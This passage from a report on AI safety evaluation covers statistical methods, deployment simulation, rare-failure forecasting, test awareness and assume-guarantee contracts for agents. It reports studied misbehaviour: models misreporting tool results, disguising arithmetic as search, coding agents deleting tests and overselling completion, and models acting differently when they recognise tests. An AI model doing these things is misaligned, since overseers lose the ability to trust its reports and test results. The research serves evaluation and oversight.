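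The UK AI Security Institute has released software for fitting such models, and *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) introduces it with three examples. One is a set of 165 tasks for AI assistants, run ten times each at several levels of reasoning effort. On most tasks the agents either succeeded every time or failed every time. Repeating a task therefore adds little information after the first run, and a statistical model that treats the ten runs as independent evidence will be overconfident. Luettgau and colleagues instead let each task have its own success rate.

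The same mistake is possible with configurations. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) warns that the usual error bars, calculated by resampling individual runs, greatly understate the uncertainty because they omit differences between scenarios and configurations. It proposes resampling the scenarios first, then the configurations within each scenario, and finally the runs. When there is little data, a fully hierarchical model can give even more stable estimates. In *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, such a model's estimates of the effect of reasoning were a quarter as sensitive to the amount of data as estimates from resampling whole groups of results.

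Better statistics cannot make up for testing too few harnesses. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 30,859 agent runs on 22 benchmarks to find out how well the rankings would hold up under new conditions. On their scale, 1 means a perfectly reliable ranking and 0 a worthless one. Rankings of complete agents, with the harness fixed, scored 0.94 to 0.99 on new tasks of the same kind. Rankings of the underlying models, which also have to hold with other harnesses, scored anywhere from 0.15 to 0.84. With unlimited tasks, the reliability of a model ranking can rise only to

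variance between models ÷ (variance between models + model–harness variance ÷ number of harnesses)

If the two variances are equal, reliability cannot exceed 0.67 with two harnesses, however many tasks the tester adds, but could reach 0.89 with eight. Most of the benchmarks with full details had only two harnesses, and none had more than three. Hardy and colleagues calculate that even infinitely many tasks would raise reliability by at most about 0.10. Gringras similarly projects that using twice as many harnesses and three times as many benchmarks would raise the reliability of the combined safety score from 0.251 to 0.51.

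Hardy and colleagues could not measure the leftover term because the data rarely included the same combination of model, harness and task more than once. An effect peculiar to one combination therefore looked the same as run-to-run variance. A developer that runs each configuration once likewise cannot tell an unlucky run from a bad configuration. Repeating at least some configurations would separate the two, but would leave fewer runs for trying others.

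### TestifAI: predicting three changes from two

*TESTIFAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) tests whether a model's results on simple combinations of input changes predict its results on complicated ones. It covers four image-recognition tasks and one language task. For handwritten digits, for example, the changes were to brightness, zoom and motion blur. Each change was either absent or applied at one of five strengths, which gives 216 combinations. TestifAI runs the 91 combinations with at most two changes, then trains a random forest (a prediction method that averages many decision trees) on those results to predict the other 125.

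If the changes acted independently, the developer could estimate accuracy under a combination by multiplying the accuracies under each change. A classifier that is right 90% of the time under one change, 80% under another and 70% under a third would be right 50.4% of the time under all three. The developer can check this method against measured results for pairs before relying on it for triples. The random forest is for cases where the results for pairs don't match the products.

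TestifAI's average error over the regions tested was below 7%, and it needed 60% to 80% fewer runs of the classifier. Skipping the three-way combinations saved 58% of the runs, and ending each test once its running score had settled increased the saving on most tasks. For the same number of tests, testing the simplest combinations produced better predictions than testing combinations chosen at random. These results are good evidence that accuracy often declines in an orderly way as changes accumulate.

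The largest errors, up to 10.9 percentage points, occurred where all three changes were at medium to high strength. TestifAI had run none of these combinations, and they are where a safety case would most need accuracy. Arif and colleagues acknowledge that the method may go wrong when an effect does not show up in single or paired changes, and recommend running some three-way tests if the developer suspects such an effect. In the invented five-setting failure, an extreme case, every single setting and every pair looks harmless outside the bad region, so a predictor trained on them would not predict the failure.

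TestifAI's predictions are also too coarse for rare failures. With an error of several percentage points, they could not have detected the failures in *M3-Test*, which made up only about half a percent of joint answers. No one has shown that an agent's unsafe actions accumulate as regularly as a classifier's mistakes.

### Estimating a whole range of prompts

System prompts are harder because they have no natural scale of strength. One approach is to collect many prompts and estimate the distribution of scores across them. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues did this with PromptEval in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024). They wrote 100 templates for asking the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects. Asking every question with every template would take 1.4 million answers per model.

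PromptEval tests the model on a small share of the possible pairs of prompt template and exam question, chosen so that every template and every question appears about equally often. It then estimates how effective each template is and how difficult each question is, fills in the missing results with predicted probabilities, and calculates a score for each template. It can also use features of the templates, such as colons and line breaks, to relate similar ones. The scores give an estimated distribution of performance across templates, including its median and tails, using about as many model calls as running the exam twice with one template.

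The method estimates the median well from little data but needs considerably more for the extremes, which safety claims often depend on. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest the 5% quantile as a measure of what an inexperienced user gets, but five of the 100 templates still fall below it. The distribution also covers only the prompts in the pool. If no one included a prompt like Grok's instruction to match the tone of extremist posts, PromptEval would not estimate its effect.

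Later work makes the assumptions behind this kind of estimate more explicit. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats prompt variants as exchangeable, meaning that before seeing any results there is no reason to expect one to behave differently from another. To make that plausible, it requires all variants to keep the same task, answer format and reasoning level. Rewordings of one airline's system prompt might meet this requirement, but the prompts of an airline, a bank and a hospital would not, so a distribution estimated from the first two is weak evidence about the third.

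### Testing the strongest configuration

For dangerous abilities, a developer can try to avoid estimating every configuration. It gives the model the best tools, plenty of time and expert prompting, and sets it a dangerous task, such as breaking into a protected network. If the model fails even then, the developer argues that it would fail everywhere else. The argument has four premises:

- The testers' set-up is at least as well equipped as any that an integrator or user will build.
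- Better equipment never makes the model less capable.
- The model performs as well as it can in the tests and does not deliberately hold back.
- The test tasks are no harder than the real ones.

If all four hold, one set of tests covers the whole configuration space, including combinations no one has thought of. Interactions don't matter, because the argument doesn't depend on predicting any particular configuration's score. The approach therefore suits claims of inability, such as Google DeepMind's claim that its model could not scheme effectively.

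In experiments by Wiedmann and colleagues, extra time and a specialist tool each sometimes made agents worse, so the set-up with the most resources may not be the strongest. Testers can partly address this by trying several strong set-ups and counting a task as possible if any of them succeeds.

Evaluators should estimate or bound behaviour separately for each task, because Hardy and colleagues found that changing the harness can change which tasks a model solves without improving its overall score. If a model solves tasks 1 to 4 out of ten with one harness and tasks 3 to 6 with another, it scores 40% with each but can solve 60% of the tasks across the two.

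Finding a strong set-up is called elicitation, and the AI Security Institute published a structured protocol for such experiments in July 2025. There is plenty of evidence that testers can miss a much better set-up. Maia Polo and colleagues cite work by Sclar and colleagues in which small changes in prompt format altered some open models' accuracy by as much as 76 points. Maia Polo and colleagues also found no consistent agreement between models about which templates work best, so testers cannot rely on the template that worked best for an earlier model. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) reports that the top-ranked prompt often changes from one evaluation to another, especially when each has a small budget.

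Information can matter even more than wording. On the redshift task, agents succeeded only when they had the full recipe, so a team testing without it would have concluded that the agents could not do the task. Someone might write such a recipe, or a better harness, long after the developer has finished testing.

A developer can allow for later improvements by leaving a margin below the score it considers dangerous. Suppose that score is 25% on a set of tasks, and the strongest set-up solves 10 of 100. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 18%, which leaves 7 points for better tools and prompts. But *Mingbird* cites a 28-point gap between harnesses, and a gain that large would be four times the margin. The result would therefore support a claim about current integrations better than a claim about next year's.

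### Why the bound does not cover mistakes

Testing the strongest set-up can give an upper bound only for harms that require skill. A weaker set-up usually makes mistakes more likely, as Claude Code's forgetfulness bug did, so the strongest one may have the lowest failure rate.

Testing the weakest set-up instead would not provide a bound either. An agent that can barely act does little damage, and the greatest risk may lie somewhere in between. Suppose the chance of a harmful mistake is the chance that the agent acts multiplied by the chance that its action is wrong:

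| Set-up | Agent acts | Action is wrong | Harmful mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 5% | 60% | 3.0% |
| Middling | 60% | 20% | 12.0% |
| Strong | 95% | 2% | 1.9% |

In this invented example, testing only the set-ups at both ends of the range would miss the one that fails four times as often as the next worst. Tests can miss poor judgement in the same way. A model that refuses a dangerous request when it can see the whole conversation might accept part of it when a harness splits the work into separate calls.

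### Searching for the worst configuration

To find mistakes, the developer has to look for the configurations where they occur. An automated search runs some configurations, discards those that seem safest and uses its remaining runs on the rest or on variations of them. Maia Polo and colleagues used a similar process of elimination to find the best prompt in a pool, and a developer could reverse the criterion to find the worst. A language model can also act as the auditor, reading transcripts and inventing new prompts or situations similar to those that nearly caused a failure.

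Such a search is efficient if each harmful setting makes the model's behaviour slightly worse by itself. With ten factors of four values each, the search could start from any configuration, try the other three values of each factor in turn, and keep the worst of the four. It would find the worst configuration after trying only 31, provided it ran each one enough times to detect the differences.

If the failure appears only when all five harmful settings coincide, nothing guides the search. It would succeed only if its starting point already had at least four of the five, which happens once in 64 attempts. Thirty-one randomly chosen configurations would include a bad one about twice as often. Ordering the tests by what caused failures in other models, as Wan and Wang did, may help here, but only if the new model shares those models' weaknesses.

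A search that finds a failure proves that one exists, but the conclusion to draw from a search that finds none depends on how it chose the configurations. If a developer tested 1,000 configurations at random, thoroughly enough to expose any bad one, and found none, it could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of all configurations are bad. In the ten-factor space, that still allows for about 3,100 bad configurations. A search that uses earlier results to choose later configurations does not support this bound, because its sample is not random.

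Developers can measure how good a search is by planting faults for it to find. Suppose it finds 45 of 50, and the developer had thought there was a 50% chance that a real fault of the same kind existed. If the search finds no real fault, that chance falls to about 9%. This calculation assumes that real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, which may be optimistic because people can only plant the kinds of fault they have thought of. Some failures may also be too rare for any practical search to find. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) found some combinations of model and question template in which failures were too rare to detect within its budget, although the true rate might not have been zero.

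### Which claims these methods can support

| Method | Average over use | Every configuration | Worst configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical estimation | Yes, with a realistic mix of use | No | No |
| Predicting from single and paired changes (TestifAI) | Yes, for failures common enough to measure | No | No |
| Estimating a range of prompts (PromptEval) | Yes, for prompts like those in the pool | No | Only a rough idea of the worst prompts in the pool |
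| Testing the strongest configuration | Little help | Yes, for inability, if all four premises hold | Rules out harms that need the missing ability |
| Searching for the worst configuration | No | Can disprove it | Shows that things can be at least this bad |

Estimation suits claims about the average because errors about individual configurations partly cancel out. If the leftover term has a standard deviation of 2 points and customers are spread evenly over 400 configurations, it adds only about 0.1 points of uncertainty to the average. If one product accounts for 30% of use, it alone adds 0.6 points, and the developer would do better to test it directly. Errors in the shared parts, such as the overall level, do not cancel. The developer also needs to know how much use each configuration gets, which none of these methods can estimate.

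## Forecasting failure rates from records of real use

A developer with records of real use doesn't have to work out how much use each configuration gets, because sessions drawn at random from the records include each configuration in proportion to its use. Premise 4, that tests resemble real use, then depends on whether future use resembles the records.

### Coverage and proportional sampling

A covering array gives common and rare combinations similar weight. In the ten-factor example, the three-way array took 45,149 runs and had about a 14% chance of including the failure that requires five particular settings. Suppose a product that accounts for 30% of all use runs in one of those bad configurations and fails one time in five. If the developer instead tested 45,149 sessions drawn at random from real use, about 13,500 would come from that product, and about 2,700 of those would fail, which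 is too many to overlook.

Proportional sampling is likely to miss rare configurations, however dangerous they are. A configuration that accounts for one session in a million has about a 4% chance of appearing in those runs. The covering array would at least include every three-way combination of its settings.

The number of configurations customers use doesn't affect how precisely a developer can estimate the average failure rate across all of them from a random sample of conversations. If a failure occurs in 10 of every 100,000 conversations, a random sample of 200,000 will contain about 20 cases, and the count will usually fall between 11 and 29. The developer would therefore estimate a rate of roughly 5 to 15 per 100,000. But before release, the developer can only sample conversations with the new model's predecessor.

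### Replaying old conversations with a new model

In June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, described how OpenAI gets round this problem. The method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
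2. Have the new model write the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. Search these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Count each kind of misbehaviour with a fixed automatic grader. The share of replies that fail is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare.

For example, if 40 of 200,000 regenerated replies misreport what a tool returned, the forecast is 20 per 100,000. The simulation stops after one reply, so it can't show how users would have reacted or how a mistake might have grown over later turns. Williams and colleagues found in early experiments that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates.

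The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four reasoning models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven categories concerned disallowed content, such as hate or help with violence. Most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished an unfinished task. For GPT-5.4, the researchers finalised their forecasts before looking at the outcomes, although they had improved the method after the model's release. Their forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

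Step 3 includes an audit because a grader can count only behaviours that someone has defined. GPT-5.1 introduced a behaviour that OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model does arithmetic with its web browser but presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues found that an automated audit of simulated GPT-5.1 replies would have revealed it before release. This was the only new form of misalignment they knew of in the period, and it was fairly common, so the result is little evidence that an audit would catch a rarer one.

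### How accurate the forecasts were

The easiest thing to forecast is whether a failure will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared simulation with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, tests built from real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The comparison covers only disallowed content, over three releases. In 13 cases the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them and the challenging prompts in 7. Three of the six misses by the challenging prompts concerned extremism, where no model failed any of the tests, so the results gave no direction. When smaller changes are included, simulation was correct in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16.

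Forecasting the rate itself is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the work, puts the median error at a factor of 1.5, which means that a true rate of 10 per 100,000 might come out as 15 or 6.7. These are six of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in failures per 100,000 replies:

| Category | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
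|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted a threefold rise in lying about tools. For the last three categories, the developer's forecasts would have been more accurate if it had assumed that GPT-5.4 would fail as often as GPT-5.2. Across all 20 categories, simulation was more accurate than that assumption in 11, but no more accurate on average.

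Simulation gave the better forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the other 9. Developers most need to know about large changes, but before release they can't tell which categories will have them. A forecast of a large change isn't reliable either. For calculator hacking, simulation forecast a rate less than a sixth of GPT-5.2's, but the real rate was more than three times GPT-5.2's.

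That forecast was too low by a factor of 21. Suppose a developer forecasts that 1 run in 1,000 will fail and claims that the true rate is at most 1 in 100. The claim would still be true if the forecast were too low by a factor of 1.5, but a factor of 21 would put the true rate above 2 in 100.

### Where the large errors came from

To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations from real use. The model and the users' messages were the same as in real use, so apart from chance, any difference in failure rates must come from the simulated environment. They then compared the replay with the original forecast, which used conversations from GPT-5.2's time, to measure the effect of changes in what users were asking.

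Most of the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from the live product, which they have since corrected. The test of premise 4 therefore used realistic conversations but failed premise 1, because the service answering them was not quite the one that customers used.

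Failure rates still depend on what users ask. They often varied more during one model's time in service than between that model and the next, although changes to the system prompt may explain part of this variation. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from a long period and later concluded that the most recent ones might have been a better choice.

Tools make a faithful environment much harder to build. An agent may call tools hundreds of times, and the results depend on files and services that have changed since the original session. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage that the developer wants to predict. In a separate experiment, Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model simulate the tool results. They took about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent, and continued them with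 GPT-5.5. The simulating model could consult the original session, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only versions of network services. It could also run the agent's commands in a copy of the code from the time of the session and return the real output.

To measure realism, they showed another model, the judge, a real and a simulated ending to the same session and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. However, the judge and the simulator were both based on GPT-5.4, and a stronger judge might have noticed more.

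Simulated tool results could be convincing and still produce wrong failure rates, so a more useful check is to replay GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 and compare the rates of misbehaviour with the real ones. OpenAI describes the simulated rates as just about within the error bars of the real rates. The simulation also predicted that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but Williams and colleagues report no comparison with GPT-5.5's behaviour after release. The experiment is good evidence that a developer with a full copy of the code can replay agent sessions realistically, but the use of such replays to forecast a new agent's failures is still untested.

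### Integrations missing from the records

The main study, by Williams and colleagues, excluded traffic from the API, ChatGPT Enterprise and Codex, as well as conversations with file attachments and those of users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The remaining sample came from a single consumer product, whose system prompt, tools and permissions OpenAI controls. Most outside integrations run through the API and use prompts and tools that this sample doesn't contain.

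Unsampled integrations matter less for a claim about the average failure rate than for a claim about one product. Suppose 80% of all use resembles the sampled conversations and fails 10 times in 100,000, while the other 20% runs through integrations that nobody sampled. Those integrations could fail in almost 5% of runs before the overall average reached 1 in 100. The developer can therefore make a claim about the average without knowing much about them, but an integrator learns almost nothing about its own product from that average.

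Failure rates can differ widely even between groups using the same kind of product. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, some from the public collection SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce, the research organisation that ran the study. An automatic judge looked for severe cases in which an agent weakened the checks on its work without permission. It found them in 1.9% of the SWE-chat sessions and in none of the 3,671 Transluce sessions. Severe overselling, such as declaring a task complete after deleting a test that the agent couldn't fix, appeared in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions and 0.1% of the Transluce sessions. The two groups may have used different models, so their habits may not explain the whole gap. Even so, a forecast based on Transluce's records would have been far too low for the programmers in SWE-chat.

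Before switching to a new model, an integrator can run the simulation on its own records by having the new model generate the next reply in stored user conversations. A firm with 10,000 stored sessions could expect about ten examples of a failure that occurs once in 1,000 sessions, but would probably see none of a failure that occurs once in 100,000. A firm launching its first product can't use this method because it has no records to replay.

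Public conversations are a possible substitute. WildChat is a collection of a million chats from 2023 and 2024, from users who agreed to publication in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Williams and colleagues regenerated the last reply in 100,000 of these chats with each of three newer models. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT data. The WildChat simulation correctly predicted which of two models would do better in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

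These results apply to chatbots much more than to agents. Sheahan and Carroll repeated the exercise with five OpenAI models in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026). In the six categories they consider most relevant to agents, including lying about tools and misrepresenting finished work, the errors were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations they sampled had no more than two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. An evaluator trying to forecast the behavior of an agent with database access would find very little in WildChat to replay.

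Outside evaluators also can't see the models' private reasoning, which helps a grader tell a lie from a mistake. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised Sheahan and Carroll's average error in the dishonesty and related categories only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but it made forecasts of concealed uncertainty about three times worse.

### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a sample

Even with perfect records, a sample can't reliably detect failures below a certain rate, which OpenAI puts at about 1 in 200,000 messages for these experiments. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more often and then correcting for it. The developer must know which conversations are risky to do this. For example, a developer could sample sessions with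 administrator rights at ten times their natural frequency, then give each one a tenth of the normal weight when calculating the average.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) take a different approach that extracts more information from queries that haven't yet caused a failure. They define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A tester who tries two queries once each may get two refusals, even though one query would produce the behaviour once in 10,000 attempts and the other once in a billion. For a specific harmful sentence, the tester can calculate the elicitation probability from the probabilities the model assigns to each token, without waiting for the sentence to appear.

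Most of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. Let Q(n) be the level that only 1 query in n reaches. A test of 1,000 queries can measure Q(100) and give a rough idea of Q(1,000), but a product that handles a million queries also needs Q(1,000,000). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, shows that under fairly general conditions the far end of a distribution takes one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel, for which

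−ln(−ln Q(n)) = c + k × ln n

The tester estimates the constants c and k by fitting a straight line to the ten highest results. The formula implies that −ln Q(n) shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. In this invented example, the developer has tested 1,000 queries, and for simplicity the line passes through just two measured points:

| Share of queries that reach this level | −ln Q(n) | Elicitation probability | Source |
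|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 13.8 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2.7 | 6.5% | Forecast |

Each number in the second column is two-thirds of the one above it. No query in the test had more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing the harmful answer, but the developer should expect the worst of 100,000 queries to produce it 1.7% of the time. Someone who sent that query 100 times would have about an 81% chance of getting the harmful answer at least once.

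The forecast depends heavily on a few measurements. If the developer had measured the 1-in-1,000 level as 1 in 20,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, its forecast for 100,000 queries would fall from 1.7% to 0.6%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes and models they tried, 72% were that close. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous error for a safety claim. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the queries, was too low 72% of the time.

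Jones and colleagues also ran an experiment that varied the system prompt, which is closer to the problem of untested integrations. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 system prompts for assistants with a range of personalities in fields such as sales and medicine. For each prompt, they measured the probability that the tested model would choose a harmful answer to multiple-choice questions, such as resisting a change that would temporarily shut it down. From tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, with an average error of 5 percentage points. The error was 14 points when no tested prompt had made the harmful answer more likely than not, which is when a forecast would be most useful. This was modestly better than the simpler method's error of 18 points.

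This method goes further than PromptEval, which needed considerably more data for extreme prompts than for typical ones. But it works only if risk rises gradually towards the extremes. In the invented five-setting failure, risk doesn't rise gradually, so if a test missed all the bad configurations, this method's estimate would be as wrong as one from hierarchical estimation.

The method also assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as future ones. Jones and colleagues did not test cases where the distributions differ, and they note that attackers adapt to a model and that users find new applications as models improve. Their simulated deployments were at most three orders of magnitude larger than the tests. They expect the line to hold for billions of queries, but nobody has checked this. For an integrator that adds a tool no earlier customer has used, past queries may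 be a poor guide even if the line fits them well.

### When models behave differently in tests

A test can have the right mix of tasks and still mislead if the model recognises it as a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts of its own work into tests and real use. It classified 99% to 100% of conventional evaluations as tests, often because of obvious signs such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". It classified only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, so by this measure, replaying real conversations removes most of the cues.

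In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, which OpenAI published in November, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how often agents on long tasks properly handled a warning, a restriction or an obstacle in safety evaluations and in similar situations in real use. All six models did worse in the evaluations. People usually worry about the opposite, that a model will behave better when it knows that someone is testing it.

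The gap may depend on how a model interprets the test's objective. It was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong objective in their reasoning. For instance, an agent that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might ignore a warning that it would follow in ordinary work. Hsu and Arnesen then changed the prompts and found that telling the agent it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, while telling it the correct objective or a wrong one moved its success rate substantially in opposite directions.

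A developer can't rely on a test to err on the safe side by making a model look worse than it is. If stating the true objective improves behaviour in a test, a model that works out the objective for itself may also behave better in the test than in real use. The gap between test and real use also varies between models, so a comparison of two models' test scores could favour the wrong one.

A later Claude model does seem to behave better when told that its behaviour is being measured. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two models a task designed to tempt them into cheating, with and without an opening line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. peralice spent a few days on the work, tested a single environment,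 and calls the result very tentative. The result doesn't necessarily contradict Hsu and Arnesen, because telling a model that its behaviour is being measured also gives it a hint about the objective.

Developers have published more about how often models recognise tests than about how this affects their behaviour. Anthropic reported that in 43% of its automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, signs inside the model linked awareness of the test to a specific choice. The figure for Mythos 5.1 was 35%. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of whether this awareness made the model's behaviour look better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't correct the audit results for the effect of test awareness.

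OpenAI has begun to track the gap between tests and real use directly, according to Hsu and Arnesen. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) divides the company's methods into fixed evaluations, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. It discusses test awareness under fixed evaluations and groups deployment simulation with monitoring, which makes sense because both rely on how people actually use the models. Fixed evaluations remain useful for rare and severe harms that a sample of ordinary conversations would probably not contain.

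Records of real use can also improve evaluations. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that it had paused internal use of a long-running model after incidents that its earlier evaluations had not predicted. It turned the failures into new tests and found that improvements on those tests led to safer behaviour in production. OpenAI advises that evaluations should match real tasks in length as well as in kind. An integrator whose agents work for days would therefore learn little from tests that end within an hour, even if every test began with a real customer's request.

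## Conditions of use: what integrators must keep true

A developer can't simulate another firm's product as closely as OpenAI simulated ChatGPT. It can still claim that the model will behave within certain limits in that product if the integrator keeps certain conditions true. Premise 5 is that integrators do keep those conditions true. Studies of agent software and hospitals suggest that many don't, sometimes because nobody stated a condition or gave them a way to check it.

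### Assumptions and guarantees

Engineers call a claim of this kind an assume-guarantee contract. The assumption, A, describes what the surroundings must provide, and the guarantee, G, describes what the component does in return. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, write such contracts for agents that use tools. In one example, A is that a policy service supplies valid authorisation information, and G is that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit. The agent satisfies the contract if everything it might do falls within

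G ∪ (not A)

Whenever the information is valid, the agent stays within the limit. If the service returns no limit and the agent refunds $4,000, it hasn't broken the contract, because the information wasn't valid. If no customer met the conditions, a developer's conditional claim could therefore be true for all of them without protecting any.

For a language model, the guarantee will usually be a failure rate. Suppose a developer has shown that its model fails in at most 1 session in 10,000 when the conditions hold, but knows nothing about the failure rate when they don't. As with misrouted requests, it must assume that every session that breaks the conditions could fail. To guarantee an average failure rate below 1 in 100, it needs evidence that fewer than about 1% of sessions break the conditions.

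Car makers have long bought parts that come with conditions of use. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, lets a supplier develop a "safety element out of context", a part designed before anyone knows which vehicle will contain it. The supplier makes justified assumptions in place of the missing information and derives the part's safety requirements from them (Intertek, 2026). Some of these are assumptions of use, which the finished vehicle must satisfy.

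For example, a supplier might design a chip that reports an internal fault within 5 milliseconds, and assume that the car will react within another 20. A car maker whose software needs 50 milliseconds would have to speed it up or show that the slower reaction is still safe. The chip maker Microchip requires integrators to fulfil every assumption of use in its safety manual. According to Electronic Design, fitting such a part to a particular vehicle system leads to a new set of tests that match the new requirements and assumptions. The supplier's safety work reduces the car maker's work, but the car maker still has to test the part in its own system.

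Dividing the work is difficult even in this industry. *Safety Element out of Context* (2012) lists distributing safety tasks along the supply chain among the challenges of applying the standard. Dividing the work is harder for language models, because a chip has a fixed set of pins and operating modes, while an agent may read any text that a customer, website or database sends it, so a developer can't list every input that its guarantee assumes. Conditions that limit what the agent can do are therefore more useful than conditions that try to describe what it will read.

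### A contract for a refund agent

Suppose a developer claims that a customer service agent built on its model will pay a wrongful refund in at most 1 session in 10,000, provided that five conditions hold. Each condition has its own check.

| Condition | Check |
|---|---|
| The agent has only three tools: order lookup, refunds and messages to the customer | The harness compares the tools with the approved list and won't start if they differ |
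| The agent's account can refund at most $200 | Before launch, the integrator attempts a $201 refund from that account and confirms that the payment service rejects it |
| A person approves every refund above $50 | The payment service demands an approval code that the agent can't create, and the integrator plants wrongful refunds to see whether staff reject them |
| The model runs on a host and software version that the developer supports | The harness records both for every session, and the integrator runs a vendor verification test like Moonshot's |
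| The refund policy in the database is current | The harness stops all refunds if nobody has confirmed the policy in the past 24 hours |

The developer can add a smaller contract for each tool. In *Soteria* (2026), a system for checking agents' plans and actions, every tool has a precondition on its inputs and a postcondition on its inputs and outputs. One rule in *Soteria* allows an agent to cancel a reservation only after looking up that same reservation. A similar precondition for the refund tool could be that the agent has looked up the order and the refund doesn't exceed the order's price. The postcondition could be that the payment service's receipt shows the same order and amount.

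Where the integrator enforces a condition affects how reliably it holds. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels. A prompt-only constraint is a request to the model, such as "never refund more than $200", and it fails whenever the model makes a mistake or follows an attacker's instructions. With a code-checked constraint, the program tests the model's output and rejects or repairs a bad value, so the constraint fails only if the check has a bug. With a capability-bound constraint, the agent has no means of breaking the rule, for example because the integrator never gave it a refund tool.

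Xiao and colleagues compared similar options on SOPBench, a benchmark with customer service procedures from seven fields, including banking and healthcare. They ran 40 tasks per field with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No procedure given | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second model judges each tool call | 24% | 98% |
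| Contract enforced in code | 90% | 98% |

When Xiao and colleagues switched to a lighter version of Gemini, the prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, but the contract still blocked 98%. This is encouraging for untested configurations, because a check outside the model doesn't depend on how the model responds to its surroundings. But the benchmark's procedures are explicit and easy to turn into code, and the contracts supervise only tool calls. In a separate test with recorded attacks, 82% of the attacks that got through involved no malicious tool call, and some of these led the agent to write a bad answer instead.

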